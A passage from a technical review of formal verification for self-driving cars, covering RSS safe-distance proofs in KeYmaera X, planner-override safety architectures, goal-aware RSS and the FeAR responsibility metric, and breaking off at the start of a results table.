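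In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to check the RSS rules for two cars in one lane. KeYmaera X works on hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A self-driving car is a hybrid system because its software sets a new acceleration at separate moments, while its position and speed change continuously.

For a car following another, their model is a loop with two steps:

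1. Control. If the gap is at least the safe distance, each car chooses any acceleration between its hardest braking and its greatest acceleration. If the gap is shorter, both cars must make the proper response. If the gap exactly equals the safe distance, the model allows either behaviour.
2. Motion. Both cars move with the chosen accelerations for any length of time up to the response time ρ, without rolling backwards. The loop then starts again.

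The model doesn't fix which acceleration a car chooses or how many times the loop repeats. A proof about the model therefore covers every controller that stays within the limits, whereas a test covers one controller in one situation.

To prove something about a loop that can repeat any number of times, one needs an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Strauss and Mitsch use one with two parts. The rear car is behind the front car, and it would also stop behind the front car if it braked at b from now on while the front car braked at B. If x and y are the positions of the rear and front cars, and v and u their speeds, the second part is

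x + v²/2b ≤ y + u²/2B

In the first example from the previous section, both cars travel at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The invariant requires a gap of only 56 m, but the safe distance is 83.2 m because the rear car may close some of the gap before it responds.

Suppose the gap is exactly 83.2 m, and for half a second the rear car accelerates fully while the front car brakes fully. The rear car covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s. The front car covers 14.0 m and slows to 26 m/s, so the gap shrinks to 81.8 m. The rear car now needs 124.0 m to stop and the front car 42.2 m, a difference of 81.8 m. The invariant still holds, but with no margin, so the rear car must start braking.

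KeYmaera X could not finish the proof by itself. An algorithm exists that can settle any inequality of this kind, but it would have taken unreasonably long, so Strauss and Mitsch had to break the problem into smaller inequalities. One of these compares the distance the rear car covers at any permitted acceleration with the distance it would cover at full acceleration.

They proved a similar result for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. Their formulas use the same minimum braking for both cars, although RSS sets a lower minimum for the car driving in the correct direction.

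They also proved that the safe distances are the shortest possible. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. Once the limits on acceleration, braking and response time are fixed, nobody can shorten the distance without losing the guarantee, so anyone who thinks RSS is too cautious, or finds 83 m excessive, has to argue for different limits.

The lateral rules remain unproved in this framework. The longitudinal model assumes that a car must stop before reversing, but a car drifting left can start drifting right without stopping first. The proof therefore doesn't cover the rule against reckless cutting in, which depends on lateral distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* also covers only motion and collisions, while *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) formalises RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

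### From the proof to running code

A working controller must specify four things that the model leaves open: what to do when the gap exactly equals the safe distance, which acceleration to choose, how long each cycle lasts and how many cycles to run. Once these are specified, one can try to prove that the controller is a refinement of the model, meaning that it can only reach states that the model can also reach. If the proof succeeds, the controller can't reach a collision, because no state the model can reach is a collision.

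Strauss and Mitsch demonstrate this with an extreme example. Whenever the gap is safe, the rear car accelerates as hard as it can and the front car brakes as hard as it can. Both actions are within the limits, so the proof still applies.

They then translate such controllers into Python, using a fixed rule for each kind of instruction. The translated code uses only assignments, arithmetic, comparisons, "if" statements and "while" loops. They also prove that the Python program reaches only states that the original controller could reach, so if the model is safe, the code is too. If a model has not been proven safe and its translated code crashes in a test, the model has the same flaw.

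The translation proof treats the numbers in Python as exact, although computers round them. Rounding errors are tiny, but they could matter because a compliant car can end up with no spare room, as the worked example above shows. Strauss and Mitsch say that this can be dealt with by interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for every value, but they leave it out for simplicity.

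For controllers that nobody has proved to be refinements, a monitor checks each step while the controller runs. Another tool, ModelPlex, derives this monitor from the model. The monitor compares the state before and after each step and checks whether the model allows the change. When one car follows another, it accepts a step if the gap was safe and both cars kept within their limits, or if the gap was unsafe and the cars made the proper response.

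Their tests produced a counterexample, but the fault was in the controller, not in RSS. They gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated as hard as its code allowed and kept accelerating for one time step when it should already have started the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and the rear car later hit the front car. If the rear car had started the proper response at the alarm, it would have avoided the crash.

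A crash without an earlier alarm would have been more serious, because it would have meant that the model itself was wrong. Strauss and Mitsch suggest looking for such crashes to find errors in models that nobody has yet proved safe. They chose their test scenarios by hand, but they expect that finding subtler errors will require an extensive search.

In another test, they varied the response time for two cars driving towards each other. The controllers accelerated fully while the distance was safe and then braked at the minimum rate. With a response time of 1 s, the cars came to rest much closer together than with 6 s. Both settings are safe according to the proof, so a developer has to run simulations like this one to see how a given setting affects the cars' behaviour.

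### Overriding the planner

To supervise software that nobody can verify, Hasuo uses a simplex architecture with three parts. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, drives most of the time and can work in any way its designers like. A much simpler baseline controller carries out proper responses. A decision module checks the RSS conditions, hands control to the baseline controller when they are about to fail, and returns it to the planner when there is enough room again.

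The proof of safety then involves only the decision module, the baseline controller and the car's motion. The planner can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the baseline controller takes over before the planner can do anything dangerous.

This also makes an incomplete list of rules useful. Where no rule applies, the planner acts as it would without supervision. Each new rule protects the car in one more scenario and needs to be proved only once. The guarantee covers only the scenarios that have rules, so a developer who relies on it must know which ones those are.

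Some of the necessary software already exists. Hasuo mentions a library that implements some RSS rules and works with simulation environments such as Baidu's Apollo. Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye has based its own self-driving car on RSS.

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, proved that this arrangement is safe. They say that others had recommended using RSS this way but that nobody had formally proved it safe.

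The planner and the baseline controller might pass control back and forth forever, so that the car never completed its manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues return control to the planner only when the gap exceeds the safe distance by a larger margin than the one that triggered the takeover. They also offer two ways to guarantee that the switching ends. The system can limit the number of switches and leave the baseline controller in control once it reaches that limit. Alternatively, it can keep the baseline controller active for a minimum time after each takeover and allow no more returns to the planner after a deadline. With either method, the planner may be unable to regain control even when the road is clear.

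Takeovers can also be unpleasant for passengers, since a proper response ignores comfort and fuel use. Hasuo describes two proposals to make takeovers rarer. One adjusts the balance between safety and other aims before the car gets close to a violation. The other allows swerving as well as braking, so the car needs less room ahead.

### Responses that also reach a goal

A car that follows only the original RSS rules avoids collisions but may never get where it needs to go, such as the shoulder during an emergency stop. Hasuo, Eberhart and others therefore developed goal-aware RSS, in which a proper response must avoid collisions and reach a stated goal.

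Their main example is a road with two traffic lanes and a shoulder. The car is in the lane furthest from the shoulder and has to stop at a particular point on the shoulder. Two cars are in the middle lane, and a third is ahead in the car's own lane. The car can merge between the two cars in the middle lane or behind both of them. To merge between them, it may have to accelerate first and could then be going too fast to stop at the stopping point. If it only keeps its distance from the car ahead, it may stay in its lane and drive past the stopping point, as happened in the group's simulations.

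To derive the rules, the group extended Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving computer programs correct. A statement in that logic consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. It means that if the precondition is true when the program starts, the postcondition will be true when it ends. For driving, the precondition is the RSS condition, the program is the proper response, and the postcondition is the goal. The group added equations of motion and a fourth part, a safety condition that must hold throughout. Without the safety condition, a proof could show that the car reaches the shoulder but not that it avoids collisions on the way.

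They divide the manoeuvre into stages and work backwards from the goal:

1. To stop on the shoulder from speed v, the car needs a distance of v²/2b. The last stage is therefore possible if at least that much road is left before the stopping point. At 14 m/s with b at 4 m/s², this is 24.5 m.
2. To move from the middle lane to the shoulder, the car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. It must also arrive on the shoulder with enough road left for the last stage.
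3. To enter the middle lane, the car needs safe gaps in that lane and must be able to meet the condition for the next lane change.
4. Before that, the car adjusts its speed in its own lane to create those gaps. To merge between the two cars, it may accelerate, hold its speed and then brake to match the car in front of the gap. To merge behind both, it slows down.

The condition for starting the first stage is derived last, and it is the RSS condition for the whole manoeuvre. If it holds at the outset, the car can complete every stage. Merging between the cars and merging behind them have different conditions, so one condition may hold when the other doesn't.

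The guarantee of reaching the goal requires the other cars to keep a constant speed. This is a much stronger assumption than in the original RSS rules, which let the car ahead brake at up to B at any moment, so Eberhart and colleagues put one supervisor inside another. The goal-aware rules take over from the planner first. If another car changes speed, the original rules take over from the goal-aware ones. The car then loses its guarantee of reaching the shoulder but keeps its guarantee against collisions, as long as nobody runs into it from behind, which RSS wouldn't hold the car responsible for.

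The system was tested in simulation with a research planner from the carmaker Mazda. The tests varied the stopping point, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. There were no collisions, and the self-driving car reached its stopping point in every setting where the other cars didn't brake.

In two runs with braking, the car started at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s. In one run, the stopping point was 180 m ahead, and the car was accelerating to merge between the two cars in the middle lane when the front car braked. The original RSS rules took over and slowed the car in its own lane. Once the front car stopped braking, the goal-aware rules resumed and the car merged into the same gap. In the other run, the stopping point was only 120 m ahead and the front car braked for longer. That gap was no longer usable, so the car merged behind both cars.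 It reached its stopping point in both runs.

The proof predicts that there will be no collisions, so their absence mainly confirms that the group implemented the system correctly. The two runs with braking are more informative, because nothing guaranteed that the car would still reach the shoulder. However, Eberhart and colleagues picked these runs as notable examples, so the runs don't show how often the car would succeed in ordinary traffic.

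*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to intersections. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses Event-B to model a goal-aware safety architecture, again for the stop on the shoulder. In Event-B, engineers start with an abstract model and prove that each detail they add is consistent with it.

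### Scoring recorded and simulated drives

To score a drive, an analyst calculates the safe distance at each moment and subtracts it from the actual gap. The result is the spare room, which is negative when the gap was too short. Hasuo contrasts this score with the minimum distance between vehicles, which ignores speed, and mentions another common measure, time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to touch if both kept their present speeds.

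The following situations, calculated with the same limits as in the worked example above, show how the measures differ.

| Rear car (m/s) | Front car (m/s) | Gap (m) | Time to collision (s) | Safe distance (m) | RSS score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | none | 3.8 | +6.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | none | 83.2 | −73.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 | none | 83.2 | −33.2 |
| 30 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 100.3 | −50.3 |
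| 5 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 | 8.2 | +0.8 |

A 10 m gap is comfortable in slow traffic and alarming at 108 km/h, but the minimum-distance metric has the same value in both cases. Time to collision does not show the danger in the second and third rows because the two cars have the same speed. In the last row, an emergency braking system with a two-second threshold would already react, but the gap is still 0.8 m longer than RSS requires, because RSS assumes the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² within half a second.

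RSS scores, like the safe distance, depend on the chosen limits. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same limits, and a company could improve its results simply by assuming better brakes.

A negative score also doesn't prove that the car drove badly, since another driver may have cut in too closely. Hasuo cites a measure that allows for this by also checking whether the car made the proper response when it needed to.

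### What the proofs leave open

The proofs assume accurate measurements. A car can allow for small errors simply by applying the rule to the worst values that its measurements allow. In the worked example, suppose the car may misjudge the gap by up to 2 m and each speed by up to 0.5 m/s. It then has to assume that it is travelling at 30.5 m/s and the front car at 29.5 m/s, which raises the safe distance to 89 m. Because the true gap may be 2 m shorter than the measured one, the car has to measure at least 91 m, about 8 m more than with perfect sensors.

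Hasuo cites work by Salay and colleagues on making RSS rules tolerate perception errors, and a more general method by Kobayashi and colleagues that works with Event-B. An extra margin can cover a perception error only if the size of the error has a known limit, and there is no such limit when the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. For errors of this kind, Hasuo suggests using a neural network's own confidence scores or looking for disagreements between different kinds of sensor data. These methods can warn of a possible mistake, but they don't restore the safety proof.

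The modelled cars also behave more simply than real ones. They change acceleration instantly, while real brakes take time to build up force. Strauss and Mitsch note that including tyre friction would make the equations of motion much harder to handle, because they would no longer have a simple solution.

A runtime monitor can help here if it checks the car's motion as well as its decisions. If a car brakes on ice and slows down less than the model predicts, the monitor can detect the mismatch and warn that the proof no longer applies, but by then the car has already used up some of the room that the proof relied on. The warning also comes too late to preserve that room if the developer chose the wrong limits and the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit B.

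Other road users may also do something that no rule describes. The KeYmaera X proofs cover two cars in a lane, and the goal-aware example covers four cars on a straight road. A cyclist passing between lanes of traffic would need another rule and another proof. Hasuo adds that the rules should account for what people know and intend. For instance, when a car signals a lane change, the duties of the drivers around it change. He lists rules for such cases as future work.

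### Agreeing on what to assume

All of these checks depend on assumptions about how other road users behave, and each company could make its own. To establish a common minimum, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued standard 2846 in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It defines the assumptions that developers of safety models for automated driving must, at a minimum, consider.

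Hasuo wrote that year that people involved in standardisation often advocated using RSS, particularly in the work on 2846. The standard is meant to be neutral between technologies, though. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, it covers what other road users can reasonably be expected to do in a set of scenarios. It excludes perception and prediction errors, and it doesn't guarantee that a whole system is safe. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still have a system with the sensor problems described above.

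In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published a companion document, 3321, on applying the standard. It covers identifying the relevant scenario and road users, deciding which assumptions apply as the scene changes, and finding and validating values for those assumptions. For a developer using RSS, this includes justifying a value for B.

An amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and kinds of road user. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists it as newly published, with the approved draft on sale and a formal reissue planned for the summer. The group's eight voting members at that time were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye was not one of them, but the report doesn't name the four companies that take part without a vote.

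## Feasible Action-Space Reduction: counting the options an action takes away

FeAR considers every move a road user could make and counts those that would avoid a collision, whereas RSS starts from limits on what other road users may do. To keep the counting simple, George and colleagues first defined FeAR in 2023 for a grid world, a simulated map of square cells in which each agent occupies one cell.

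In each time window, an agent either stays put or moves one to four cells up, down, left or right, so it has 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 possible actions. The paper writes S0 for staying, R1 for one cell to the right, L2 for two cells to the left, and so on. All agents have the same 17 actions, choose at the same moment and keep a constant speed until the window ends. The simulation checks for collisions as they move. Agents that collide stop in the last safe cell they occupied. A move that would take an agent off the map also counts as a collision.

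An action here is a speed, so an agent's speed in one window doesn't limit its speed in the next. An agent that has just moved four cells to the right can immediately move four cells to the left. Real cars can't do this, and the Delft group's 2025 version uses accelerations instead.

### The formula

To count an agent's feasible actions, one holds everybody else's moves fixed, tries all 17 of the agent's own and keeps those that avoid a collision. What the agent actually did makes no difference to the count. The score of agent i towards another agent j compares two such counts:

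FeAR(i, j) = Z( (n(s, A′, j) − n(s, A, j)) / (n(s, A′, j) + ε) )

- s is the state of the grid world, meaning the map and the position of every agent.
- A is the list of moves that all the agents actually make.
- A′ is the same list, except that i makes its expected move, μ, instead of its actual one.
- n(s, A, j) is the number of feasible actions j has when the others move as in A, and n(s, A′, j) is the number when they move as in A′.
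- ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero.
- Z keeps the score between −1 and 1 by turning anything above 1 into 1 and anything below −1 into −1.

If we ignore ε and Z, the score is the number of options that i's move takes from j, divided by the number j would have had if i had made its expected move. George and colleagues use a ratio because some agents have few options whatever the others do. For example, walls limit the options of an agent in a dead end, and its neighbours shouldn't get a high score for that.

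The clipping only affects courteous moves, because an agent can't lose more options than it had. If a move raises another agent's options from two to five, the fraction is −1.5 and the score is −1. Raising them from two to four also scores −1, so the score doesn't distinguish between very courteous moves. Gains and losses of the same size can also score differently. Cutting an agent's options from ten to five scores 0.5, but raising them from five to ten scores −1. This matters when averaging scores over several agents, because a move that takes five options from one agent and gives five to another can look courteous overall.

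An agent's score towards itself has its own formula:

FeAR(i, i) = Z( n(s, A, i) / (n(s, A″, i) + ε) )

In A″, every agent except i makes its expected move. The result is the share of i's options that remains after everyone else has acted. George and colleagues suggest reading the abbreviation here as "feasible action-space remaining". A value of 1 means i has at least as many options as it would if the others had all made their expected moves, and 0 means it has none. The paper puts these values on the diagonal of a table with the acting agents down one side and the affected agents along the other.

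### The move de rigueur

George and colleagues call the expected move, or move de rigueur, a heteronomous mandate, meaning a rule that comes from outside the agent. The move can depend on where all the agents are, but not on what the others are about to do.

An agent that makes the expected move scores zero, because A and A′ are then the same list. The group intended this, since they hold that an agent that follows the norm should carry no responsibility. An agent can therefore restrict others and still score zero, as when a parked car that should be parked blocks most of what its neighbour could do.

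The score is also zero if j would collide whatever i did, because j then has no feasible actions in either count. In 2025 George and colleagues pointed out that this agrees with the principle that nobody is responsible for what they couldn't have avoided.

The expected moves must be collision-free when taken together. Otherwise, two agents could crash while each made its expected move. Each would then score zero towards the other, so by this measure neither would have influenced the crash.

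### Two agents in a lane

In the simplest case study, agents 1 and 2 are in a single lane, with agent 2 to the right. Judging from their available moves, there is one empty cell between them, two to the left of agent 1 and at least four to the right of agent 2. Moving up or down is never feasible because it would take them out of the lane.

The expected move for both agents is to stay. If agent 2 stays, agent 1 has four feasible actions: L2, L1, S0 and R1. If agent 1 stays, agent 2 has six: L1, S0, R1, R2, R3 and R4. George and colleagues compare three instances against these counts. In (a) the agents move one cell apart, in (b) both move one cell to the right, and in (c) they move towards each other and collide in the empty cell.

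| | (a) Apart | (b) Both right | (c) Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves of agents 1 and 2 | L1, R1 | R1, R1 | R1, L1 |
| Feasible actions of agent 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Feasible actions of agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Score of agent 1 towards agent 2 | (6 − 7)/6 = −0.17 | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 |
| Score of agent 2 towards agent 1 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 | (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25 |
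| Options remaining to agent 1 | 5/4, clipped to 1 | 5/4, clipped to 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Options remaining to agent 2 | 7/6, clipped to 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

George and colleagues swap the last two values for instance (c) in their published 2023 paper. They give 5/6 for agent 1 and 3/4 for agent 2, but the values calculated from their counts are 3/4 for agent 1 and 5/6 for agent 2.

When the agents move apart, each is courteous to the other. When both move right, agent 1 is assertive because it closes in on agent 2, while agent 2 is courteous because it makes room for agent 1.

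In the collision, each agent removes exactly one of the other's options, but agent 2 has the higher score because agent 1 had only four options to begin with, so losing one restricts it more. This is sensible if the score is meant to reflect how confined an agent ends up, but it also means that the score doesn't measure how badly an agent moved. The two agents made mirror-image moves, and their scores differ because they had different amounts of space around them.

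### The same moves against other baselines

A car on an open road would not normally be expected to stay put, so George and colleagues recalculate the example with two other norms. If both agents should move one cell to the right, each would have five options when the other complies. If both should move two cells to the right, agent 1 would have six options and agent 2 would have four.

The number of options that each actual move leaves the other agent stays the same as before. Only the number to compare it with changes. The paper's counts give these scores towards the other agent:

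| Actual move | Both should stay | Both should move one right | Both should move two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 moves one left | −0.17 | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| Agent 1 moves one right | 0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agent 2 moves one right | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Agent 2 moves one left | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Agent 1's move to the right always leaves agent 2 with five options. The move is assertive if agent 1 should have stayed, neutral if it should have moved one cell, and courteous if it should have moved two. Moving two cells would have put agent 1 in agent 2's starting cell and forced agent 2 to move. By moving only one, agent 1 lets agent 2 stay where it is. The classification of agent 2's move to the right changes in the opposite direction.

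All three baselines are collision-free. Requiring this rules out some combinations. For example, agent 1 can't be expected to move two cells to the right while agent 2 stays, because they would collide. But at least three sets of expectations remain, and which agent counts as assertive depends on which set is used.

### When a third agent changes the score

The next case study has three agents at an intersection. Agents 1 and 2 approach from the left, with agent 1 behind, and agent 3 comes from above. The expected move is again to stay. The table below gives the scores towards agent 2, which is between the other two. Each instance from (b) onwards changes one agent's move and keeps the other moves the same.

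| Instance | Change | Collision | Score of agent 1 | Score of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Agent 2 stays while the others move | None | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| (b) | Agent 1 moves faster (R4) | Agents 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| (c) | Agent 2 moves forward (R1) | None | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| (d) | Agent 2 moves further (R2) | Agents 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| (e) | Agent 3 stays | None | 0.4 | 0 |

Agent 1 does the same thing in (d) and (e), but its score towards agent 2 falls from 0.7 to 0.4 because agent 3 no longer crosses in (e). The score is a share of the options that agent 2 would have had given everyone else's actual moves, and agent 3's move affects the number of those options.

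Suppose agent 2 has ten options if both neighbours stay, agent 3's crossing removes four of them, and agent 1's approach removes three different ones. If agent 3 stays, agent 1 removes three of ten options and scores 0.3. If agent 3 crosses, agent 1 removes three of the remaining six and scores 0.5. If both moves removed the same options, agent 1's score would instead fall when agent 3 crosses, possibly to zero, a problem known as causal overdetermination.

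Lane edges and other fixed obstacles have a similar effect. In 2025 George and colleagues found that adding them raised the scores, because the affected agent started with fewer options. It seems reasonable to count taking away one of someone's last two options for more than taking away one of ten, but this is less reasonable if a penalty is based on the score, since agent 1 and agent 3 choose at the same moment and neither can know what the other will do.

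From (b) to (d), the scores towards agent 2 don't change, although agent 2 is first hit from behind, then escapes, then collides with agent 3. Agent 3 scores 0.6 even when it touches nobody. George and colleagues defend this by arguing that both neighbours restrict agent 2, so both share some responsibility for its situation, whichever one it hits. They are thinking of disputes over cases such as a car swerving to avoid one vehicle and hitting another.

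The scores 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so they aren't shares of a single total. With two agents, a positive score and the fraction of options remaining add up to 1, so one can read them as dividing responsibility between the two. With three or more, each score is a separate comparison, so one can't use the scores directly to split a repair bill.

When agent 2 moves one cell forward, it is courteous to agent 1, with a score of −0.2, and has no effect on agent 3. When it moves two cells, it is still courteous to agent 1, but it enters agent 3's path and scores 0.2 towards agent 3. Adding the two scores for this move would hide that agent 1 gained options and agent 3 lost them.

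A baseline in which every agent stays gives none of them priority. To give the vertical road priority, George and colleagues suggest a baseline in which agent 3 moves down two cells and the others stay. If agent 3 made that move, it would score zero towards agent 2, however much it restricted agent 2's options. The baseline can therefore represent right of way, which RSS handles with separate rules for junctions.

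### Ten thousand random lanes

George and colleagues generated 10,000 instances with four agents in a lane ten cells long to test whether FeAR could be used to pick out interesting scenes from a large number. They drew the positions and moves at random with equal probability. The agents could only stay or move right, as on a one-way road. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 ways to place four agents and, with five possible moves each, 5⁴ combinations of moves, so 3.15 million instances are possible.

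For each instance, they squared each agent's score towards every other agent and added up the squares. Squaring keeps courteous and assertive scores from cancelling out. They then looked at the instances with the lowest and highest totals.

Several instances had the lowest total, which was zero. In one of them, three agents stay and the fourth tries to move right but is already at the end of the lane. No agent moves, so every score is zero.

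The instance with the highest total has no collision either. All four agents move, three of them at full speed. Each is courteous to the agents behind it, which would crash into it if it stayed still, and assertive to the agents ahead of it. George and colleagues conclude that the total reflects how much the agents' actions depend on one another.

That description is fair, but the total doesn't measure danger. The highest-scoring scene out of 10,000 is a line of cars moving off together, as they should when a traffic light turns green. It scores highest only because the baseline action is to stay. Since no cars collide, those same four moves would also be an acceptable baseline, and every score would then be zero. To find aggressive driving, one would look for large positive scores, as the paper also suggests, and use a baseline that suits moving traffic.

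The measure behaves as intended in the two extreme instances, at either end of the scale, but these don't show how well it ranks the thousands of instances in between. The paper has no human judgements of these scenes to compare the measure with.

### Do all options count the same?

Every feasible action counts equally. In instance (b) of the lane example, agent 1's move takes only one option from agent 2, reversing by one cell. Agent 2 can still stay where it is or drive forward at any speed, so on a one-way road it has lost no useful option. Agent 1 still gets a score of 0.17 for being assertive.

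If we count only staying and moving right, agent 2 has five options in both cases and agent 1's score drops to zero. Agent 2's score towards agent 1 goes from −0.25 to −0.5, because agent 1 now has three options instead of two. Although the cars behave exactly as before, agent 1 no longer counts as assertive and agent 2 counts as twice as courteous.

George and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all of an agent's actions as equally likely. Weighting actions by likelihood would require the kind of behavioural model they set out to avoid. They noted in 2025 that FeAR doesn't require any particular definition of a feasible action. One could exclude moves that break traffic rules or lead to near misses, so that reversing on a one-way road would not count as feasible.

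This helps with options that nobody should use, but the remaining options still count equally, even if only one takes the driver where he wants to go. The line between feasible and infeasible is also coarse, because a light scrape against the edge of the lane removes an option just as a head-on crash does.

### One instant and perfect information

FeAR covers a single time window and takes the situation at the start of that window as given. Suppose agent 1 moves up behind agent 2, which stays in place, and both agents then stay in place for the next window. Agent 1 scores 0.17 in the first window and zero in the second, although agent 2 still can't reverse. Similarly, if a driver boxes someone in and then behaves normally, the driver's later scores don't reflect the earlier restriction.

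The group acknowledges this and lists a version for sequences of actions as future work. For now, an investigator can calculate the score for every window of a recording, but has to decide how to combine the scores.

The 2023 paper also assumes perfect information, so the calculation uses every agent's position and move, including those a driver couldn't have seen. A driver who pulls out in front of a cyclist hidden behind a van gets the same score as one who saw the cyclist and pulled out anyway, which is right for a measure of causal responsibility.

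The paper's assumption that all agents know their expected moves is harder to accept. One of the group's objections to RSS is that in mixed traffic, where people drive among automated vehicles, some road users may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out. The same people may not know their move de rigueur. The group answers that expected moves should match how people behave and what they are capable of, so drivers who have learned to stop at an intersection shouldn't be expected to drive through it. Noncompliance is also less of a problem for FeAR, which can score any move and doesn't guarantee safety, than for RSS, whose guarantee against collisions depends on compliance.

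George and colleagues say that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents, which rules out real-time use. They suggest training a machine-learning model to approximate the scores. But the formula seems to need less computation. For k agents, it needs at most 17 × k × (k + 1) simulated joint moves, or 340 for four agents, so the exponential growth may come from their implementation or from evaluating every combination of moves.

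### Who chooses the baseline

The lane example shows that whoever sets the expected move can decide whether an action counts as assertive or courteous. In 2025, George and colleagues described two alternatives to the legal view of the expected move as non-culpable. Psychologists can see it as what people do quickly and without deliberating, while engineers can see it as the default or fail-safe action programmed into an automated vehicle.

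Ideally, these would all be the same move, but they can differ. Drivers in a fast lane may habitually keep their speed where the law requires them to slow down. The engineering view has a weakness if manufacturers apply it themselves, because a company could program its cars to push forward at intersections, declare this to be their default, and get a score of zero every time.

Defining expected moves by hand for every situation would take enormous work, and some situations are impossible to foresee. George and colleagues hope that good general norms, such as always keeping a safe time gap, would make the difficult cases rarer. They also propose two ways to automate the task. One is norm synthesis, a family of methods that generate rules for a group of agents. These methods can help find sets of expectations that don't conflict, but there may be several such sets, and somebody still has to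 say which one is preferable.

The other is to treat the RSS proper response as the expected move. RSS suits this because its no-collision proof provides the consistency FeAR needs, at least on the roads the proof covers. FeAR would in turn make RSS less all-or-nothing. The driver who brakes at 3.9 m/s² instead of the required 4 m/s² should score close to zero, because he has hardly changed anyone's options. George and colleagues add that some departures from the proper response benefit other road users, and that FeAR could classify these as courteous.

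RSS usually gives a range of permitted behaviour, while FeAR needs a single expected move. If the analyst picks the minimum rate b as the expected braking for a car that has lost its safe distance, a driver who brakes harder than b but within the limit B obeys RSS but may count as assertive towards the car behind. If the distance is safe, RSS gives even less guidance, because it allows any acceleration within the limits. The analyst must therefore choose a point within the range after regulators have set the limits.

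For pedestrians, the 2025 paper uses a social force model, in which people move as if nearby people repelled them. The model captures the habit of stepping aside but doesn't guarantee that nobody collides. The paper reports that the model's moves were collision-free in the scene studied, but anyone using it elsewhere would have to check again.

George and colleagues want people from several fields to agree on the expected moves. In the meantime, an investigator can calculate the scores under every reasonable baseline. In the lane example, agent 1's move to the left is courteous and agent 2's is assertive under all three baselines, so people can accept those results without agreeing on the norm. The scores for the two moves to the right change sign depending on the baseline, so people have to agree on the norm before they can classify those moves.

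## Feasible Action-Space Reduction for continuous motion

In the 2025 version of FeAR, each agent enters the time window with a velocity and chooses an acceleration, so its momentum limits where it can go. Because an agent has infinitely many accelerations to choose from, George and colleagues can't count the feasible ones. They instead measure how much of the action space is feasible and use that measurement in the same formula in place of the two counts.

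### From a count to a volume

An action is an acceleration with a magnitude between zero and a maximum, a_max, and any direction in the plane. The acceleration stays constant throughout the window, an assumption the Delft group takes from research on how people control their movements. A pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² covers 1.0 m in the next second instead of 1.5 m.

The calculation for one affected agent has four steps:

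1. Divide the time window into short intervals. For each interval, draw a square around every other agent where it starts and where it ends, and take the convex hull of the two squares, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains both. The hull stands for the ground that the agent covers in that interval.
2. Cut the affected agent's action space into cells. Each cell is a range of magnitudes combined with a range of directions, for instance 1.0 to 1.5 m/s² and 10 to 20 degrees.
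3. Work out the paths for the four accelerations at the corners of a cell, and take the hull around all four in each interval. The cell is feasible if this hull never touches an obstacle or another agent's hull for the same interval.
4. Multiply each feasible cell's range of magnitudes by its range of angles, and add up the results. The total is the hypervolume of the feasible action space.

With a_max at 4 m/s² and steps of 0.5 m/s² and 10 degrees, there are 288 cells of equal volume. If 144 of them are feasible, the agent has half of its action space left.

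The cells and hulls introduce small errors. A cell that is only partly blocked counts as fully blocked, and two agents that pass the same spot at slightly different moments in an interval count as colliding. Both errors make the feasible space look smaller than it is. A third error makes it look larger, because the outer edge of a cell is an arc and the hull of its corners cuts the arc off. At 4 m/s² over 2 s, the missing sliver is 3 cm deep for cells 10 degrees wide and 61 cm deep for cells 45 degrees wide. Finer cells and shorter intervals reduce all three errors but require more computation.

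### The robot and the pedestrian

In the group's main example, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down to make room. The expected move for both is to keep their speed and direction.

Suppose the pedestrian would have had a feasible volume of 100 if the robot had carried on as expected. The U-turn reduces it to 70, so the robot's score towards her is (100 − 70)/100 = 0.3. By slowing down, she increases the robot's feasible volume from 100 to 110, so her score towards the robot is (100 − 110)/100 = −0.1. The robot is assertive and the pedestrian is courteous, which is how most people would describe the scene.

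The pedestrian has 70% of her options left, so her value is 0.7. The robot has more options than it would have had otherwise, so its value is clipped to 1. George and colleagues interpret these values as each agent's causal responsibility for its own trajectory.

The options the pedestrian loses are mostly gentle accelerations. She can no longer keep walking at nearly the same speed, but she can still make many of the stronger changes of speed or direction.

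### Following and colliding

The group tested the measure on twelve constructed cases that cover the common ways in which two or more agents can compete for space: one blocks another's path, their paths merge or cross, or they meet head-on. In all twelve, agents are expected to keep their speed and direction. Three of the cases have one agent following another:

| What the agents do | Follower's score towards leader | Leader's score towards follower | Follower's options left | Leader's options left |
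|---|---|---|---|---|
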